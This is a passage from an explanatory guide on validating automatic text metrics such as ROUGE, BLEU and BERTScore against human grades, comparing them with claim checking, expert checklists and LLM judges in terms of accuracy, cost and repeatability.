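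| Answer-level correlation of ROUGE-L with the average grade | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.82) |
| Answer-level correlation of length with the average grade | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| System-level correlation of ROUGE-L with the average grade | 0.60 (−0.49 to 0.96) | 0.94 (0.38 to 1.00) |
| Average ROUGE-L of the six systems | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.35 to 0.62 |
| ROUGE-L of the copied question | 0.20 | 0.12 |
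| ROUGE-L of a random answer | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L of a second human answer | 0.21 | 0.66 |

The company should not use ROUGE-L on the explanations. It is hardly better than length alone, it scores the copied question above at least one real system, and it scores a human answer no higher than the machlines' answers. On product details, ROUGE-L agrees with the graders nearly as well as they agree with each other, and it ranks the extra texts in a sensible order. These results justify using it to screen single answers of this kind.

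#### What counts as good enough

Reiter took his cutoffs from a German institute that decides when a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's health. A correlation of 0.85 or more is high, and one below 0.70 is too low for the measurement to serve as a substitute. These are reasonable targets for a text metric too, but the lower end of the interval should also be acceptable. In the example, the system-level correlation for product details is 0.94, but the interval extends down to 0.38 because there are only six points. The company would need to test more systems before relying on ROUGE-L to rank them.

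Validation also needs to be repeated, because a metric that passed last year may fail on new systems, especially if their answers are longer or in a different style. Reiter lists BLEU's correlations with human evaluations of news translation at ten yearly conferences. For German-to-English translation they ranged from 0.12 to 0.90, and for English-to-German from −0.43 to 0.83.

#### How to calculate the intervals

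Bootstrapping estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample. A program draws 100 questions from the original 100 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. After doing this 1,000 times, it drops the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results. The range of the remaining results is the 95% interval.

When the program computes a confidence interval for a metric's correlation with human ratings, it should resample the systems as well as the questions. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, checked how often a 95% interval for system-level correlation contained the correlation for new systems and new texts. On three datasets, the interval did so 58% to 70% of the time when only the texts were resampled, and 82% to 98% of the time when both were. Intervals from resampling both can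 be very wide. For ROUGE-2 and the *SummEval* ratings of relevance, the interval for Kendall's τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could be ordering anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of the pairs of systems wrongly.

The same researchers recommend a permutation test for checking whether one metric is better than another. A program puts both metrics on the same scale, swaps their scores for about half of the answers at random, and recalculates the difference between their correlations. If random swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

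Agreement between graders also needs an interval. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) uses such intervals to compare model and human ratings of recorded conversations. For seven of eight qualities, the interval for model–human agreement overlapped the one for human–human agreement. For audio clarity, the model–human interval (0.00 to 0.30) was entirely below the human–human interval (0.34 to 0.58). Overlap doesn't prove that a model is as good as a person, since small samples produce wide intervals that overlap easily.

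Once the metric has passed, the company should score every available question, not only the 100 that people graded. Deutsch and colleagues found in 2022 that using about 11,500 news articles instead of 100 reduced the variance in systems' average scores by around 99%. The larger sample makes the metric's ranking of systems stable, but that ranking may still be wrong.

#### Settings to report

Because packages differ, a report should give:

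- the exact version of the metric, such as ROUGE-Lsum F1, and the package and its version number
- how the program splits words and sentences, and whether it ignores capitals or uses stemming
- for BLEU, the smoothing method and whether the score pools all answers or averages single scores
- for BERTScore, the encoder, layer, idf setting and rescaling, and what share of the answers it cut off
- how many references each question had, who wrote them, and how the program combined their scores
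- any step that shortened or cleaned the answers before scoring
- the average length of the answers and references, and the number of questions

### Getting more from the same metrics

#### True and false references

*TruthfulQA* is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each has several true and several false reference answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) scored a candidate answer by its similarity to the closest true reference minus its similarity to the closest false one, and counted it as true if the score was positive.

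One question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Suppose the true reference is "nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot" and the false one is GPT-3's answer, "if you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis". Three invented candidates get these ROUGE-1 scores:

| Candidate | Against the true reference | Against the false reference | Difference | Label |
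|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing harmful happens to your knuckles | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 | true |
| cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis | 0.24 | 0.47 | −0.24 | false |
| you will not develop arthritis | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.25 | false |

The method gets the first two right because words common to both references cancel out, but it gets the third wrong because denying a false belief usually means repeating its words.

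The table shows how often the labels matched human ones. It also shows how often they would match if every answer got the same label, "true" or "false", whichever matched more often. GPT-judge is a version of GPT-3 that the researchers trained on labeled answers to these questions.

| Answers | ROUGE-1 | One label for all | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, standard prompt | 89.0% | 79.6% | 96.2% |
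| GPT-3, prompt that encourages truthfulness | 91.9% | 58.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-3, prompt for long answers | 66.6% | 64.3% | 79.8% |
| Human answers | 71.7% | 94% | 89.5% |

With false references, ROUGE-1 separated true from false answers far better than it could have with true references alone, at least for GPT-3's short answers. Many of the answers to the second prompt were probably easy cases such as "I have no comment". On long answers, the method was barely better than calling everything false. It also rejected more than a quarter of the human answers, even though about 94% of all the human answers were true. BLEURT, the trained metric from the section on negation, did only slightly better than ROUGE-1 on the standard prompt, at 90.8%.

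The method also needs someone to predict the likely mistakes. That is realistic for well-known misconceptions, but not for every number or name that an LLM could get wrong.

#### A reference adapted to the answer

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a new reference for each candidate answer by having an LLM correct that answer, given the question and the grading criteria. The metric then compares the original with the corrected version, so an answer that needs few changes scores high.

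This would raise the true medicine answer's ROUGE-1 from 0.17 to 1.00, because a good reviser would leave that answer unchanged. The reviser would correct the false answer by swapping "adults" and "infants" back. The false answer would score 0.67 on ROUGE-L and 0.59 on BLEU-4, so both metrics would rank the true answer above the false one. ROUGE-1 would still give the false answer 1.00, because the correction only changes word order.

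To compare two answers, the reviser corrects one of them, chosen at random, and can use the other as guidance. The chosen answer has an advantage because the correction keeps much of its wording. Choosing at random stops this advantage from consistently favoring the first or second answer, but the advantage can still decide a single comparison.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, as a reviser and as a judge. They tested both on three sets of answer pairs with human preferences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

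| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reviser with BLEU | 64.5% | 63.9% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Llama reviser with ROUGE | 62.0% | 63.5% | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| Llama reviser with BERTScore | 62.3% | 62.3% | 54.4% | 59.7% |
| Llama as a judge | 67.4% | 61.1% | 51.1% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% | 74.9% |

The old metrics did about as well as the small model did as a judge, though both were well behind GPT-4. On LLMBar, which contains answers that look good but don't follow the instruction, the small model was close to guessing, whether it was judging or revising. When GPT-4 did the revising, the metrics came close to GPT-4's performance as a judge.

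The method needs an LLM call for every answer or every pair, so the metric is no longer almost free. It also depends on the reviser's knowledge. If the reviser misses a wrong dose, the "corrected" version keeps it and the answer gets a high score.

#### Extracting the short answer

An LLM can also copy the short answer out of a long reply before scoring. On Arabic question answering, this sharply improved the metrics' agreement with human judgments. Extracting "Karel Kryl" from "The singer is Karel Kryl" would raise the ROUGE-1 score from 0.57 to 1.00. The LLM should copy the words exactly, including any errors, because otherwise it may correct a wrong answer before scoring.

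### Alternatives that look at content

#### Checking claims against a source

Claim checking tests whether a trusted text supports what an answer states:

1. An LLM splits the answer into separate claims, each understandable on its own.
2. A search program finds passages about each claim in a trusted source.
3. A model decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't settle it.
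4. The score is the share of claims with support.

Unlike a similarity score, the result shows which sentence is wrong. It also credits a correct fact that no reference answer mentions, if the source contains it.

The score depends on how finely the LLM splits the text. Suppose an answer states that the owner owes the builder 9,000 dollars for the roof, but the source gives 4,000. Treated as one claim, the sentence scores 0 out of 1. Split into "the owner owes the builder money", "the amount is 9,000 dollars" and "the debt is for the roof", it scores 2 out of 3. In *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier methods for splitting texts without regard to the task, which can make evaluations inconsistent.

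A long answer can also raise its share of correct claims by adding obvious truths, and omitting the main warning doesn't lower that share. Checking whether the answer includes the important points from the source catches omissions.

#### Expert checklists

A checklist fixes in advance which points matter. *ExpertLongBench* has 1,050 examples of 11 professional tasks, such as summarizing a legal case or writing a clinical note. Experts designed or helped validate a checklist for each task. The evaluation works as follows:

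1. For each item on the checklist, an LLM extracts the relevant information from the reference, or writes "N/A" if there is none.
2. An LLM does the same for the candidate.
3. Another LLM compares the two extracts item by item, in both directions.
4. Precision is the share of items where the reference contains everything in the candidate's extract. Recall is the share where the candidate contains everything in the reference's extract.

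Suppose a case summary is scored on a three-item checklist, so the wording of the rest of the summary doesn't affect the scores. The reference gives the cause of action as unpaid wages, the legal basis as a labor statute, and the remedy as back pay and damages. A candidate that matches the first two but gives the remedy as back pay only has a precision of 3/3, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80. If it gave the remedy as an injunction, precision would also fall to 2/3.

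The best of 11 LLMs had an average F1 of 26.8%. The models produced relevant content for over 67% of the required points, but that content was often wrong. A reader who checked only whether each topic appeared would have overrated them.

Writing the checklist for legal summaries took more than ten hours of expert work, but most of the evaluation after that is automatic. GPT-4o's extracts from the references were over 90% faithful and complete on the two tasks the researchers examined most closely. In the comparison step, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with a Cohen's κ between 0.81 and 0.89. That is high, but two LLMs can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with experts would be.

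#### LLM judges

An LLM judge is the easiest of the three to set up. The evaluator gives it a prompt with the question, the criteria, one or more answers to judge and sometimes a reference answer. The judge outputs a score or a preference, often with reasons. When comparing two answers, the evaluator should run the judge again with their order swapped and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

LLM judges agreed with people more often than ROUGE and BERTScore did on most open questions in the earlier sections, but they are much less reliable on very long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other outputs that averaged about 9,250 tokens. Measured against expert verdicts, eight model configurations with four kinds of instruction had an average accuracy of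 56.4%. The best judge, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4%.

Part of this poor result comes from the scoring. A judge had to match the experts' ties exactly, and a refusal or an input too long for the model counted as wrong. The study didn't include Claude, Gemini or any OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.2, so the strongest current judges may do better. It also didn't test ROUGE or BERTScore, so it provides no evidence that they would have done better than the judges.

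Three weaknesses stand out in the results:

- **Order.** When the researchers swapped two medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its first choice in 55.6% of pairs. For Kimi-K2.6 the figure was 23.3%. On creative writing, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in 78.7% of pairs.
- **Padding.** A user asked how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of a molecule is uncertain. One response of about 12,000 tokens covered general software instructions at length and gave the actual problem a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.
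- **Similar concepts.** Another response of about 14,000 tokens explained the wrong streaming technology, one with a similar name. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

Reference material helped the judges when it settled the question. It raised their average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7% on reasoning problems with a definite final answer, but only from 52.6% to 58.7% across all the datasets with references. Written criteria helped on research reports but lowered accuracy on medical reviews.

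Earlier LLM judges also had trouble with long answers. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 test on short factual questions, a GPT-3.5 judge agreed with people on 93.6% of answers from a system that gave very short replies, but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's longer ones. Checking whether Bing Chat's answers contained the reference answer's words matched people's judgments 82.3% of the time. Two people agreed with each other on at least 95.5% of answers from every system.

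### Cost, repeatability and openness to inspection

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE and BLEU | Almost nothing, once references exist | Identical with the same program and settings | Every matching word |
| BERTScore | A small model run for each text | Nearly identical with the same encoder and software | Which tokens matched, but not why their vectors are similar |
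| Claim checking | Several LLM calls per answer, and a good source | Varies with the model and how it splits the text | Each claim and the passage that supports it |
| Expert checklist | Hours of expert work per task, then LLM calls | Better than a general judge if the items are specific | Each required point |
| LLM judge | One or two LLM calls per answer or pair | Varies with the model, the instruction and the order | A written explanation |
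| Expert grading | The highest | Experts disagree | The expert's reasons and answers to questions |

The older metrics need little computation. According to *AutoMetrics* (2025), the work of matching n-grams for BLEU grows with the product of the candidate's and reference's lengths. For two 300-word texts, that is about 90,000 simple operations, which take a tiny fraction of a second. But someone still has to write the references, and that can cost more than running a judge that doesn't need them.

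Repeatability is the metrics' clearest advantage. Evaluators can recalculate a 2026 ROUGE score exactly in 2036, while a company may change or withdraw the model behind an LLM judge. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using an open-weight model that they store themselves. In *ExpertLongBench*, scores from one such model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a 0.88 correlation with GPT-4o's.

The methods are more evenly matched in how easily they can be inspected. Anyone can trace a ROUGE score to the matching words, but that doesn't show whether the answer is good. A judge's explanation is about quality, but it may not reflect what determined the verdict. Claims and checklists are easier to verify, because an expert can check and correct one disputed point without regrading the whole answer.
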